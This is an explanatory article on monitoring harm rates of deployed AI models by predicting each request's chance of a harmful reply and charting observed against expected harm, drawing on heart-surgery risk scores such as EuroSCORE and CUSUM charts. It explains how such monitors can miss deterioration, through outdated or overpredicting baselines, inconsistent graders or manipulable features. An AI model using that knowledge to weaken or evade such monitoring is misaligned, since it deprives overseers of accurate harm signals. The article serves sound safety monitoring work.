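# Predicting the Chance of a Harmful Output for Each Request, as the Baseline for Monitoring AI Harm Rates

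## Why a harm rate needs an expected value for each request

Risk adjustment is a statistical method for judging results when some cases were riskier than others from the start. Heart surgeons have used it for decades to compare the number of deaths among their patients with the number expected given the patients' condition. A company that runs an AI model can grade a sample of the model's replies and track the share that are harmful from month to month, but that share depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers. To separate the two with risk adjustment, the company predicts the probability of a harmful reply to each request, adds up the predictions, and compares the total with the number of harmful replies that occurred.

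Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a month, some ordinary and some risky. In January, it gives harmful answers to 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and 200 in 100,000 risky ones. The example uses invented figures and leaves out chance variation.

| | Ordinary requests | Risky requests | Harmful replies expected at January's behaviour | Harmful replies observed | Observed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
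| January | 990,000 | 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| February | 970,000 | 30,000 | 70 | 70 | 7 |
| March | 997,500 | 2,500 | 15 | 30 | 3 |

In February the harm rate more than doubles, but only because risky requests rise from 1% to 3% of the traffic. The model responds to both types of request exactly as it did in January. In March the model answers each type harmfully twice as often, but the rate returns to 3 per 100,000 because most of the risky requests have gone. Someone watching only the rate would investigate the February increase and miss the change in the model in March.

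Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts of AI incidents mix the willingness to report, the scale of use and the harm per use. Dividing by the number of requests removes the scale of use, but the resulting rate still depends on what people use the AI for. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the rate at which test drivers take over from the software reflects the chosen routes and conditions as well as the software. For chatbots, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's measured rates often changed more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. Part of that change may come from edits to the system prompt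 (the standing instructions a company gives its model), so it does not cleanly measure how requests changed.

### The terms

A *request* is one user turn together with the conversation before it, to which the model gives one reply. A user who asks about a medicine and then types "and how much is too much?" has made two requests, and the second includes the first exchange. A *harmful output* is a reply that a fixed grading procedure assigns to a defined category of harm, such as working instructions for a burglary under a category for non-violent crime. *Case mix* is the make-up of the incoming requests by risk. For example, it might be 99 ordinary requests to 1 risky one in January and 97 to 3 in February. The term comes from medicine. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns, 1998) uses it to cover both the type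 of operation and the patient's condition.

The *expected harm* of a request, p, is the predicted probability that its output will be harmful. *O* is the observed number of harmful outputs in a set of requests, and *E* is the sum of p over the same requests. January's E is 990,000 × 0.00001 + 10,000 × 0.002, or 29.9. In comparing hospitals, Lenzi and Pildava define the expected number of events the same way, as the number that would have occurred if standard rates had applied to a hospital's actual patients. The ratio O/E is correct in all three months: 1 in January and February, and 2 in March.

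The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25, or one to four. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. Statisticians usually describe an increase in risk by how much it multiplies the odds, because that works at every level of risk. Doubling a probability of 0.6 gives an impossible 1.2, whereas doubling its odds, from 1.5 to 3, gives a probability of 0.75. Each doubling of the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds. For rare events, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability, so a harm that occurs 200 times in 100,000 would occur 399 times.

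Good predictions need both discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well they rank risky cases above safe ones. In January two thirds of the harmful outputs came from the 1% of requests in the risky group, so even this crude two-way sorting discriminates well. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among 100,000 requests with an expected harm of 0.002, about 200 should receive a harmful output. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. If someone doubled every prediction in the example, the ranking would stay the same, but E for March would be 30 instead of 15, and the chart would no longer show the deterioration. Woodall, Fogel and Steiner stress accuracy in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality* because the chart detects departures from the predictions, so errors in the predictions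 lead to errors in the chart.

### What the risk model estimates

The *risk model* is the function that estimates p, the probability that the *reference deployment* would answer a request with a harmful output, from the request's features. A reference deployment is a particular model version with its safeguards, over a stated period.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest formal definition. The risk of a query c is the probability that h(x; c) = 1, where x is a reply that the model draws at random in response to c, and h is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The randomness matters because a model can answer the same query safely a thousand times and then answer it harmfully. Even if each request has only a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, a million requests a day produce one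 harmful reply a day on average.

A risk model for monitoring is coarser than this definition because it gives the same p to all requests that have the same features, and that p is at best the average of their individual probabilities. It is also broader, because the reference deployment includes the filters around the model as well as the model itself.

After the company replaces the model, p is a counterfactual: the chance that the old system, the reference deployment, would have failed on a request it never received. This is why March's E is 15. An analyst who refitted the risk model on March's own data would get an E of 30 and see nothing wrong.

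### Choosing the reference

Some reference has to stay fixed, and the choice of reference determines what a ratio above 1 means.

Using last month as the baseline is easiest, but it detects slow changes poorly. If the odds of harm rise by 5% every month, each monthly comparison gives a ratio of about 1.05, which is well within chance variation when E is 30. After a year the odds are 80% higher, and no monthly comparison has flagged the rise. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, raised this objection to the 1998 heart-surgery method, which kept adding new operations to its baseline. They instead fitted their risk model to the 2,218 operations that one British centre performed in 1992 and 1993, and charted the following five years against it.

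When a company releases a new model, the previous model is the natural baseline, because the company wants to know whether the new model handles today's requests worse than the old one would have. Williams and colleagues use the previous deployment's rates as one of their baselines. However, this comparison treats the old model's faults as normal, and several slightly worse releases in a row can add up in the same way as the slow monthly rise. There is also little data for the comparison when the new model attracts requests that the old one rarely received. A company that still has the old model can run it on those requests and grade the replies.

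Comparing the harm rate with an agreed standard instead tests whether the system is good enough. For AI models, the standard might be a permitted harm rate for each type of request. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) allows for both a baseline measured from the model's own behaviour and one set from outside. In surgery, the standard is often an average over many hospitals, and *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring implant operations, acknowledges that this treats the national average as acceptable.

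A general risk model can be a poor baseline for detecting change. In *A Comparison of Internal Versus External Risk-Adjustment for Monitoring Clinical Outcomes*, Koetsier, de Keizer and Peek simulated intensive care units with half, equal and double the odds of death that such a model predicted. In half of the scenarios, they multiplied the odds by 1.5 after the first year. Charts based on each unit's own first year detected the rise within five years in 89% to 94% of runs. With the general model as the baseline, the chart for the unit with half the predicted odds never signalled a rise in the year after it happened, and in 97% of runs it signalled an improvement. The chart for the unit with double the predicted odds raised an alarm in every run, even when nothing had changed.

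In the same simulation, about a third of the own-history charts gave a false signal within five years when mortality stayed constant, against 11% for the average unit under the general model. This is probably because a first year of some 600 admissions gives only a rough estimate of a unit's normal level. An AI deployment with millions of requests can have the same problem, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of harmful outputs. With 30 of them in a reference month, the standard error is about 18% of the estimated level.

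The best reference for detecting deterioration is a fixed period of the company's own deployment, long enough to contain many harmful outputs. Comparisons with a standard belong on a separate chart. The reference will eventually need updating because a risk model starts to overpredict once the process improves, and Woodall and colleagues advise periodic updates. If the company makes these updates on announced dates and keeps the old risk model running alongside the new one, the old model will still show a slow deterioration that the updates could otherwise hide.

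### Prompt danger, reply harm and severity

Much existing safety software produces a *prompt risk score*, a classifier's score for how dangerous a request looks. This score can be far from p, the chance of a harmful output. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and had an AI grader label the replies. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. The prompt and reply labels agreed for 50.46% of the pairs, barely better than chance. Part of the gap arises because two of the four datasets used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions, which doesn't always involve a request for anything harmful.

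The same data show why p has to be specific to a deployment, since no property of the prompt alone could predict which models will reply harmfully. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

Dangerous-looking prompts mostly get safe replies, and harmless-looking ones sometimes get harmful replies. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), people at Microsoft rated 1,250 prompts and their replies separately from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases and more severe in 3%. Of the 141 harmful replies, 32 (23%) followed prompts rated 0. A risk model that gave such prompts an expected harm of zero would miss all 32. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so these percentages do not carry over to ordinary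 traffic.

Of those 141 harmful replies, 95 were low severity, 39 medium and 7 high. Observed-minus-expected charts count each as one event, as does the usual CUSUM chart, which keeps a running sum of evidence and raises an alarm at a set limit. Garcia-Lorite and Merino show an alternative, expected loss, which multiplies each outcome's probability by its loss. E then becomes the sum of p times the average loss from a harmful reply to that kind of request, and O becomes the total loss from the harmful replies that occurred. With losses of 1, 10 and 100 for the three levels, the seven high-severity replies would make up 59% of the total. A weighted chart therefore gives the most severe events more influence, but it is much noisier because a few cases can move it. Separate counts for each level avoid the arbitrary loss values but leave very few events at the highest level.

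### The comparison with surgery

In the surgical version, the patient corresponds to the request, the operation to the reply, and death within 30 days to the harmful output. Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 heart operations with 461 deaths (6.6%). They predicted each patient's risk from the Parsonnet score, a points system based on age, diabetes and similar factors, and the predictions ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, and a chart without risk adjustment signalled that they were doing better than their colleagues. One experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled that he or she was doing worse. Neither signal remained after adjustment, because the trainees had operated on lower-risk patients and the experienced surgeon on higher-risk ones.

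The analogy is weakest here because people agree on whether a patient has died but often disagree on whether an output is harmful. Two human annotators who read the same 1,050 exchanges for Mishra and colleagues marked 161 and 103 of them as harmful. Automatic graders can do much worse. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the replies in their collection by category, only 23% of its harmful labels matched the human ones, and it missed about half of the harm that people had found. Changing the grader can therefore change the measured harm rate even when the model stays the same.

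Harmful outputs are also far rarer than surgical deaths. Williams and colleagues report between 2 and 322 harmful outputs per 100,000 replies for the categories they tracked in GPT-5.4, compared with 6,600 deaths per 100,000 operations at the heart centre.

Users also react to the model. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, and a trick that works spreads to other people. Requests from one determined user are therefore not independent, although Woodall and colleagues note that surgical charts almost always assume independence. The conversation before a request also contains the model's own earlier replies. If a worse model lets conversations become more dangerous, later requests have a higher p, and the adjustment hides part of the deterioration. Steiner and colleagues warn of a similar problem with surgeons who, knowingly or not, overstate their patients' risk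 beforehand and so always seem to beat the prediction. Computing the features from the user's turns alone would reduce the problem but make the predictions somewhat less accurate. It would not remove the problem, because users respond to what the model wrote.

### The state of the evidence

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published system that combines a calibrated expected harm for each request with a fixed reference deployment and a chart of observed against expected harm. Mengesha and colleagues find no validated method of any kind for monitoring AI after deployment. The closest methods track overall risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test in which an unchanged model began receiving harder questions and the monitor raised an alarm. That alarm is correct if the aim is to know that users are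 getting more wrong answers, but it does not show whether the model or the questions changed. *WATCH*, another monitoring method, adapts to mild shifts and raises alarms on harmful ones, but it also lacks an expected harm for each request.

The case for such a system has to rest on evidence about its parts. Surgical registries contain decades of real outcomes, but for much more common events. Mathematical derivation shows how p should enter a chart, provided that p is right. Benchmark tests compare ways of predicting a harmful reply, but they use prompts that researchers selected, so they provide more evidence about discrimination than about calibration. Experiments that sample one request thousands of times measure p directly, though so far mostly on small models. Statistical theory indicates how much data calibration requires when p is a few in 100,000. Measurements of deployed systems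 provide real rates, but outsiders can seldom check them. A calculated example can test the arithmetic from risk table to alarm, but not whether the risks in the table are correct.

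## Heart-surgery registries and the risk scores built from them

Heart-surgery registries show that a risk model can keep ranking patients well over decades of use but come to predict too many deaths. This happened with the Parsonnet score and both generations of its European successor, EuroSCORE.

### The Parsonnet score

Parsonnet, Dean and Bernstein (1989), in *A Method of Uniform Stratification of Risk for Evaluating the Results*, wanted to predict deaths from objective data that any hospital would have. They took 3,500 consecutive open-heart operations, compared possible risk factors with the outcome one at a time, and chose 14. They left out a few others because they were not objective enough or hospitals did not always record them. Each factor carries points, and the patient's total is the predicted percentage chance of dying within 30 days.

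They then scored 1,332 new operations at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center and sorted the patients into five bands of predicted risk, from 0–4% to 20% and over. Predicted and observed mortality had a correlation of 0.99. A second model, which used logistic regression (a method that adds the effects of the factors on the log-odds scale), had a correlation of 0.85. However, correlation is a poor test of calibration, because it would have been 1 even if the score had predicted exactly twice as many deaths as occurred in every band.

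Other surgeons still found Parsonnet's score too subjective. At the 1998 meeting where Nashef, Roques and colleagues presented *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)* (1999), someone asked what the new system offered the many people who already used Parsonnet's. Samer Nashef answered that EuroSCORE was much more objective. He said that Parsonnet's score overestimated risk and had needed several revisions to correct for this, and that EuroSCORE would not have that problem.

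### EuroSCORE

The data came from heart operations in eight European countries in late 1995. Nashef and colleagues built the score on 13,302 patients and tested it on another 1,497. An international panel of surgeons first judged the candidate risk factors on objectivity, credibility, availability and resistance to falsification. A factor also had to be present in at least 2% of patients to enter the statistical model. Nashef and colleagues then removed two factors that predicted death, urgent operation and chronic heart failure, because they were "liable to distortion". The surgeon whose results are under review has some say in whether an operation counts as urgent.

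Seventeen factors remained: nine about the patient's general condition, four about the heart and four about the operation. Age adds one point for every five years, or part of five years, over 60. A previous heart operation adds three points and an emergency operation adds two. As with Parsonnet's score, the total is roughly the percentage risk of death.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), or c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. EuroSCORE's AUC was 0.79 on the patients used to develop it and 0.76 on the test patients.

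Calibration looked good overall, with 4.7% observed mortality against a predicted 4.8%. It was worse among the 4,529 patients with the lowest scores (0 to 2), of whom 0.8% died against a predicted rate of about 1.3%. Nashef and colleagues reported very good overlap between observed and expected mortality in all three risk groups, but the 95% interval for observed mortality in this group, 0.56% to 1.10%, lies below the prediction. Most of these patients were also in the development data, which should have made the fit look better than it was.

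Whole-number points are part of the cause. A patient with no risk factors scores zero, which means a predicted risk of 0%, and the next possible prediction is 1%. Points also tend to be too low for patients with several risk factors, because each factor roughly multiplies the odds of death instead of adding a fixed percentage. A surgeon from Denver suggested at the 1998 meeting that a handheld computer could work with odds ratios directly. The logistic EuroSCORE, published in 2003, used odds ratios in this way with the same 1995 data. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, the logistic version was meant to correct the underestimates for high-risk patients.

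### One patient's risk in EuroSCORE II

Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, rebuilt the model with data on 22,381 patients who had heart operations at 154 hospitals in 43 countries between May and July 2010. They fitted it on 16,828 patients and kept 5,553 for testing. It has 18 factors, most of them from the original score, and it comes only as a logistic formula:

p = e^L / (1 + e^L), where L = −5.324537 + the sum of (coefficient × value) over the patient's risk factors.

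L is the log-odds of death in hospital. As an example, suppose a 72-year-old woman is having one heart valve replaced in a planned operation. Her kidney function and her heart's pumping are moderately impaired, and light exertion makes her breathless. Age is coded as 1 up to 60, plus 1 for each further year, so hers is coded as 13.

| | Added to the log-odds | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
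| Constant | −5.325 | (starting odds 0.0049) |
| Age 72 (13 × 0.0285) | 0.371 | 1.45 |
| Female | 0.220 | 1.25 |
| Moderately impaired kidneys | 0.304 | 1.35 |
| Moderately impaired pumping | 0.315 | 1.37 |
| Breathless on light exertion | 0.296 | 1.34 |
| Single valve operation, not a bypass | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| Total | −3.813 | (final odds 0.0221) |

Odds of 0.0221 correspond to a probability of 0.0221/1.0221, or 2.2%. An emergency operation would add 0.704 to the log-odds, which doubles the odds and brings the risk to 4.3%. For an otherwise identical patient already in a critical state, for example on a ventilator, the emergency would raise the risk from 6.1% to 11.7%. The emergency therefore adds about 2 percentage points for the first patient and more than 5 for the second, whereas the 1999 points system adds 2 for both.

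That older system gives the woman 7 points (three for age, one for sex, one for reduced heart pumping and two for an operation other than a bypass), so it predicts a 7% risk. This differs from the newer model's 2.2% partly because the older system uses cruder arithmetic and partly because it describes European surgery in 1995, while the newer model describes surgery in 2010.

In the test patients, EuroSCORE II had an AUC of 0.81. It predicted 219 deaths (3.95%), and 232 patients died (4.18%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

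### Ranking lasted and calibration did not

Before replacing the old versions, Nashef and colleagues applied them to the 2010 patients. Observed mortality was 3.9%, but the points version predicted 5.8% and the logistic version 7.57%. That is about 870 deaths, against predictions of about 1,300 and 1,690. The two versions ranked patients equally well, with AUCs of 0.7894 and 0.7896, as good as in 1999, even though their predictions differed by almost 400 deaths.

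Overprediction this large can hide a serious rise in deaths on a chart of O against E. A hospital with average results for 2010 that performed 1,000 operations a year and used the logistic version as its baseline would record 39 deaths against 76 expected, so its chart would show 37 lives saved each year. If mortality then rose by half, to 58 or 59 deaths, the chart would still show 17 or 18 lives saved. The death rate would have to nearly double before O reached E. The hospital could not detect this problem from the model's good AUC.

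The main explanation is that surgery improved. The 2010 patients were older than those of 1995 (64.7 years on average, up from 62.5), and more of them had severe heart failure, kidney disease or lung disease, but fewer died. Nashef and colleagues conclude that risk-adjusted mortality fell by nearly half. The fall is a third when calculated with the points version of the formula. The hospitals in the 2010 study also volunteered, and Nashef and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals able and willing to supply data may have better results than others.

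In UK national data, the gap between predicted and observed mortality widened year after year among patients of similar age. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that between 2002 and 2016 the mean logistic EuroSCORE of patients aged 70 to 79 rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while their in-hospital mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. The ratio of observed to expected mortality (O/E) therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.28. By 2016, mortality in this age group could have more than tripled without exceeding the prediction.

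*Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (Cardiothoracic Surgery Registration Committee of the Netherlands Heart Registration, 2023) checked EuroSCORE II against 103,404 Dutch procedures from 2013 to 2019, one three-month period at a time. EuroSCORE II also predicted too many deaths, and did so throughout, even in 2013, only three years after hospitals had collected the data used to build it. But it ranked patients by risk better than it had in its original test.

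| Model and patients | Observed mortality | Predicted mortality | O/E | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE points, 1995 patients | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.98 | 0.79 (development), 0.76 (test) |
| EuroSCORE points, 2010 patients | 3.9% | 5.8% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Logistic EuroSCORE, 2010 patients | 3.9% | 7.57% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| EuroSCORE II, 2010 test patients | 4.18% | 3.95% | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| EuroSCORE II, Dutch patients 2013–2019, by quarter | 1.9–3.6% | 3.4–4.2% | 0.50–0.95 | 0.82–0.89 |

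The Dutch figures may combine two problems, a reference that has become outdated and one that never fitted Dutch hospitals. EuroSCORE II describes an average over 43 countries, so Dutch hospitals could have been better than that average from the start. A single O/E ratio is not enough to separate the two problems.

A single correction factor does not fix every prediction either. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weight of each risk factor change over time. The weight of operative urgency stayed fairly stable, but poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta became less dangerous than the fixed model assumed. If a hospital scaled all its predictions down by the same factor, E would still be too high for some kinds of patient and too low for others, and a change in case mix would shift the chart again. Hickey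 and colleagues conclude that the models need to be either refitted periodically or updated continuously.

The errors can run in opposite directions. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality* (2026) describes refitting the score to 45,016 Dutch bypass operations and testing it on 16,374 Swedish ones. The new version was better calibrated than the original. According to a summary by CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons, the original tended to predict too few deaths in high-risk patients. This may be partly because the new study counted deaths up to 120 days after surgery, whereas EuroSCORE II predicts only deaths in hospital.

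Nashef and colleagues wrote in 2012 that "no model is future-proof" and announced that work on a third version of EuroSCORE had begun. The EuroSCORE project now warns users of "calibration drift" and says the model needs recalibrating again. Its website still offers EuroSCORE II as the current calculator and lists EuroSCORE 3 as in development.

### Risk-adjusted charts in hospitals

Even a modest risk model can prevent a false alarm. *Direct comparison of risk-adjusted and non–risk-adjusted CUSUM analyses* (Novick, Fox and colleagues, 2006) charted 793 bypass operations by one surgeon in Ontario, counting death or any of ten major complications as a bad outcome. The chart without risk adjustment signalled a deterioration between operations 461 and 478, but the adjusted chart never did. The patients just before that point had been riskier than usual, with an average predicted risk of 16.6%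 for operations 401 to 450, compared with 12.6% for the first fifty.

The underlying model had only seven factors and an AUC of 0.69, well below EuroSCORE's. But it was fitted to 2,608 patients at the same hospital over the same years, so it was not out of date. Those patients included the surgeon's own 793, which makes the comparison somewhat lenient, because a real decline in the surgeon's results would also have raised the predicted risks. Novick and colleagues describe the overall effect of the adjustment as modest, since the two charts stayed close together for most of the five years.

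A much larger test comes from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum for Early Detection of Hospitals With Excess Perioperative Mortality* (Chen, Chidi and colleagues, 2023) used records of 697,566 patients who had operations other than heart surgery at 104 hospitals between 2011 and 2016. At the end of every quarter, the department normally calculates each hospital's O/E ratio for deaths within 30 days of surgery and flags hospitals with excess deaths. The paper compared those flags with the signals of a risk-adjusted CUSUM, the running sum that raises an alarm at a set limit, over 2,496 hospital quarters (24 quarters for each hospital).

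| Flagged by | Hospital quarters | Share of all 2,496 | Share of the 274 O/E flags also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E at the end of the quarter | 274 | 11.0% | |
| At least one CUSUM signal | 830 | 33.3% | 72.6% (199) |
| More than one CUSUM signal | 311 | 12.5% | 42.7% (117) |

The CUSUM signals came a median of 49 days before the quarterly figures. The median ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) also rose with the number of signals, from 0.63 in quarters without a signal to 1.28 in quarters with one and 2.49 in quarters with four or more.

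The earlier warning is an advantage, although any method that updates with each patient will warn sooner than one that waits for the end of the quarter. The signals' accuracy is harder to judge. Of the 830 quarters with at least one signal, 631 had no O/E flag. Some of these signals may have caught short periods of poor care that a quarterly average hides, and others may have been due to chance. The study can't be used to tell which, because it compares two statistical methods and has no independent review of the care patients received. The link between signals and O/E is weak evidence that the signals are accurate, because the same deaths raise both.

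*Comparative Effectiveness of Risk-adjusted Cumulative Sum and Periodic Evaluation* (Massarweh, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same programme, used a different form of CUSUM. At hospitals that CUSUM flagged and the quarterly ratio did not, a median of only two deaths within five days triggered the alarm. Some of these clusters then grew, to as many as eight deaths, and the quarterly method still missed them. Hospitals flagged by both methods performed a median of 129 more operations between the CUSUM signal and the end of the quarter. An earlier alarm might have prevented some deaths among those patients, but nobody acted on the signals, so neither study shows that it would have.

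A company that monitors an AI model with a CUSUM can expect it to find candidates for investigation early and in large numbers. The CUSUM signaled in a third of all hospital quarters, and at that rate reviewers need a way to check each alarm with little effort. Requiring a second signal cuts the number of alarms by more than half, but the CUSUM then misses most of the quarters that the O/E method flags.

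### Choosing features, outcome and reference

The surgical scores use only what is known before the operation. Nashef and colleagues recorded how long each patient in the 2010 study spent on the heart-lung machine, but the final model does not include it. If it did, a surgeon who became slower would have a higher E, and the adjustment would hide the problem that the chart should reveal. Likewise, a risk model for AI harm should use only features that the reply cannot affect, which rules out the reply's length and whether the AI refused.

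Features should also be hard for the people whose work is under review to manipulate. EuroSCORE's designers removed "urgent" in 1999 for this reason, but EuroSCORE II restored it, as one of four levels of urgency, because it improved the predictions. In the Netherlands, the share of planned operations then fell from 75% to 54% between 2013 and 2019. The Dutch committee's summary does not establish whether patients were sicker or hospitals changed how they used the label. In EuroSCORE II, "urgent" multiplies the predicted odds of death by 1.37. If hospitals relabelled a fifth of their average-risk patients as urgent without any change in their condition, E would rise by about 7%.

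The size of the operation raises a similar difficulty, since the surgeon chooses it. When a surgeon from Jena questioned why EuroSCORE II included it, Nashef conceded that a devious colleague could upgrade a procedure fairly easily. But for every such objection, Nashef had received ten complaints that the old score treated a valve replacement the same with or without five bypass grafts. A company faces the same choice when it decides whether to predict harm from a label that its own staff or model assigns to a request. The label may improve the predictions, but someone has to audit a sample of the labels against the original requests.

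A risk score can use few variables and lose little accuracy. EuroSCORE had 17 factors and an AUC of 0.79, and fifteen years of research and a larger database raised this only to 0.81. Surgeons had a practical reason to keep the list short, because hospital staff had to collect every item. That reason mostly doesn't apply to AI, because software can compute hundreds of features of a request with almost no effort. But developers still need to check each feature and measure it the same way every time. Nashef and colleagues hoped to use troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, but gave up because hospitals used different tests with different normal ranges. A new version of a classifier that scores requests can cause the same problem, because it may give the same requests different scores. The old version should stay in service as long as the risk model uses its scores.

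A model that predicts death after surgery must specify which deaths count. In the hospitals that could supply the data, 4.0% of patients died before discharge, 4.0% died within 30 days, and 4.6% met at least one of these criteria. Nashef and colleagues chose death in the hospital that operated, because every unit could report it and only 57% of patients had a known status at 30 days. Nashef explained that if the model had used later deaths, hospitals that followed up their patients would have reported higher mortality than those that did not. A harm rate has the same weakness if graders examine some conversations more closely than others, or if they start to look further into each conversation than in the reference period.

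A predicted risk is hard to interpret without knowing which population the model was built on. Nashef and colleagues tell surgeons who are advising a patient to multiply the EuroSCORE II prediction by their own unit's ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E), calculated from at least a year of recent work and updated regularly. This adjustment makes sense for advising patients, but a monitoring chart needs a fixed reference, and whoever publishes the risk model should state which deployment and dates that reference covers.

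The reference also needs planned reviews. EuroSCORE went fifteen years between datasets, but companies change AI models and their safeguards far more often than surgery changes, so even an annual review would be too infrequent. A sensible plan would be to compare O with E, overall and within bands of predicted risk, at fixed intervals and after every release. Analysts should refit the risk model only after they establish why the two differ. A falling O/E means that the chart is losing its ability to detect harm, but the surgical record shows that people can easily welcome the fall and not act on it.

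### Events a thousand times rarer

Registries provide little evidence about predictions as small as an AI harm rate requires. The lowest risk that EuroSCORE II can give is 0.5%, for a man of 60 or younger having a planned bypass with no other risk factors. That is 500 in 100,000, higher than any harm rate that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4. The database therefore can't be used to check whether the logistic formula still works at 3 in 100,000.

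The rarity of harmful outputs is an even larger obstacle. The 2010 database contains about 870 deaths among 22,381 patients. At a rate of 3 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, 22,381 requests would probably produce one harmful output or none, and a company would have to grade about 29 million replies to find 870.

Even with so many deaths in the data, the surgeons could not check the low-risk predictions precisely. Nashef and colleagues sorted 15,952 patients into ten groups by predicted risk. The top group had 280 deaths against 283 expected, while the lower five groups together had 68 against 87 expected. That shortfall is near the limit of what chance would produce, so it is hard to say whether the model overpredicts for low-risk patients or those patients were lucky. Most requests to a chatbot carry far less risk than these patients did.

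Rules for choosing factors also work poorly when the events are rare. The 1999 requirement that a factor be present in at least 2% of patients protected the score from unreliable weights. But in the example of a chatbot with a million requests a month, it would have excluded the risky requests, which made up 1% of January's traffic and drew two thirds of the harmful replies. In heart surgery, a rupture of the wall between the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack added four points to the 1999 score, more than any other single condition. Only two patients in the 2010 data had one and both survived, so the factor was dropped from the model. Nashef and colleagues reassure surgeons that other factors, such as urgency, still account for most of the risk. A rare type of request with nothing else unusual about it would have no other factors to account for its risk.

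Small errors in recording outcomes also matter more when harm is rare. Nashef and colleagues excluded 295 patients, just over 1% of those remaining at that stage, because nobody had recorded whether they survived. With mortality near 4%, the missing outcomes could make only a moderate difference to the measured rate. If 3 in 100,000 of a company's replies were harmful and 1% went ungraded, the ungraded replies would outnumber the harmful ones by more than 300 to 1. They could include most of the harmful replies if the difficult conversations were the ones left ungraded.

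Finally, each operation happens only once. Whether the woman with the valve replacement lives or dies, the result won't show whether her own risk was 2% or 4%, so researchers using the registry can only compare groups of similar patients. But a company can estimate the risk of a single request by sending it to its model thousands of times and counting how often the reply is harmful.

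## How expected harm enters the charts

The simplest way to use the expected harm p of each request is to keep a running total of observed minus expected harmful outputs (O − E). A harmful output adds 1 − p to the total, and a safe reply subtracts p. If the predictions are right and nothing has changed, the gains and losses cancel on average. For example, a thousand requests with p = 0.002 should produce, on average, two harmful outputs that add 0.998 each and 998 safe replies that subtract 0.002 each, so the total gains and loses 1.996.

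### The observed-minus-expected chart

*Monitoring the results of cardiac-surgery by variable life-adjusted display* (Lovegrove, 1997) introduced this chart to heart surgery. The original version plots expected deaths minus observed deaths, so the line rises when patients do better than predicted. According to University College London's *Better clinical outcome monitoring and healthcare quality through the use of graphical methods*, the researchers spent months at seminars and meetings in a London hospital to learn how surgical teams talked about outcomes. One of the first plots showed a trainee's bad period and marked recovery, which a table of averages would have hidden.

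The chart is easy to read because its height is a number of cases. The invented chatbot's observed harms matched the expected number in January (30) and February (70), but in March there were 30 when 15 were expected. Its O − E line would stay level for two months and then climb by 15. Hospitals adopted the chart quickly. Queensland's health department uses it for 34 outcomes in 64 public hospitals. England's regulator uses it to present results in a programme that has handled over 650 alerts, and 60–70% of recent alerts led to improvement plans. Those figures show that hospitals act on alerts, but they don't measure how many problems the chart itself found.

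It is hard to decide how high the line must climb before someone investigates, because chance alone will eventually carry it past any fixed limit. Each request adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, so when p is small the standard deviation is about √E. With 30 expected harms a month, that is 5.5 after one month and 19 after a year. A limit that widens with √E allows for this growth, but it reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the chatbot does slightly better than predicted for 12 months and the line falls to −25. If harms then double, the line gains 30 a month and takes more than two months to reach a limit of two standard deviations, which by then is about +41. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe this as a chart building up credit.

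*Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* describes a method that, after every operation, compares deaths among the most recent patients with deaths among all earlier ones. The recent group includes enough patients for 16 expected deaths, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the death rate. The first alarm came at operation 1,651. The Parsonnet risk score predicted 26.4 deaths among the last 313 patients, but the unit had been having 39% fewer deaths than the score predicted. The method therefore expected 16 deaths, and 27 patients died.

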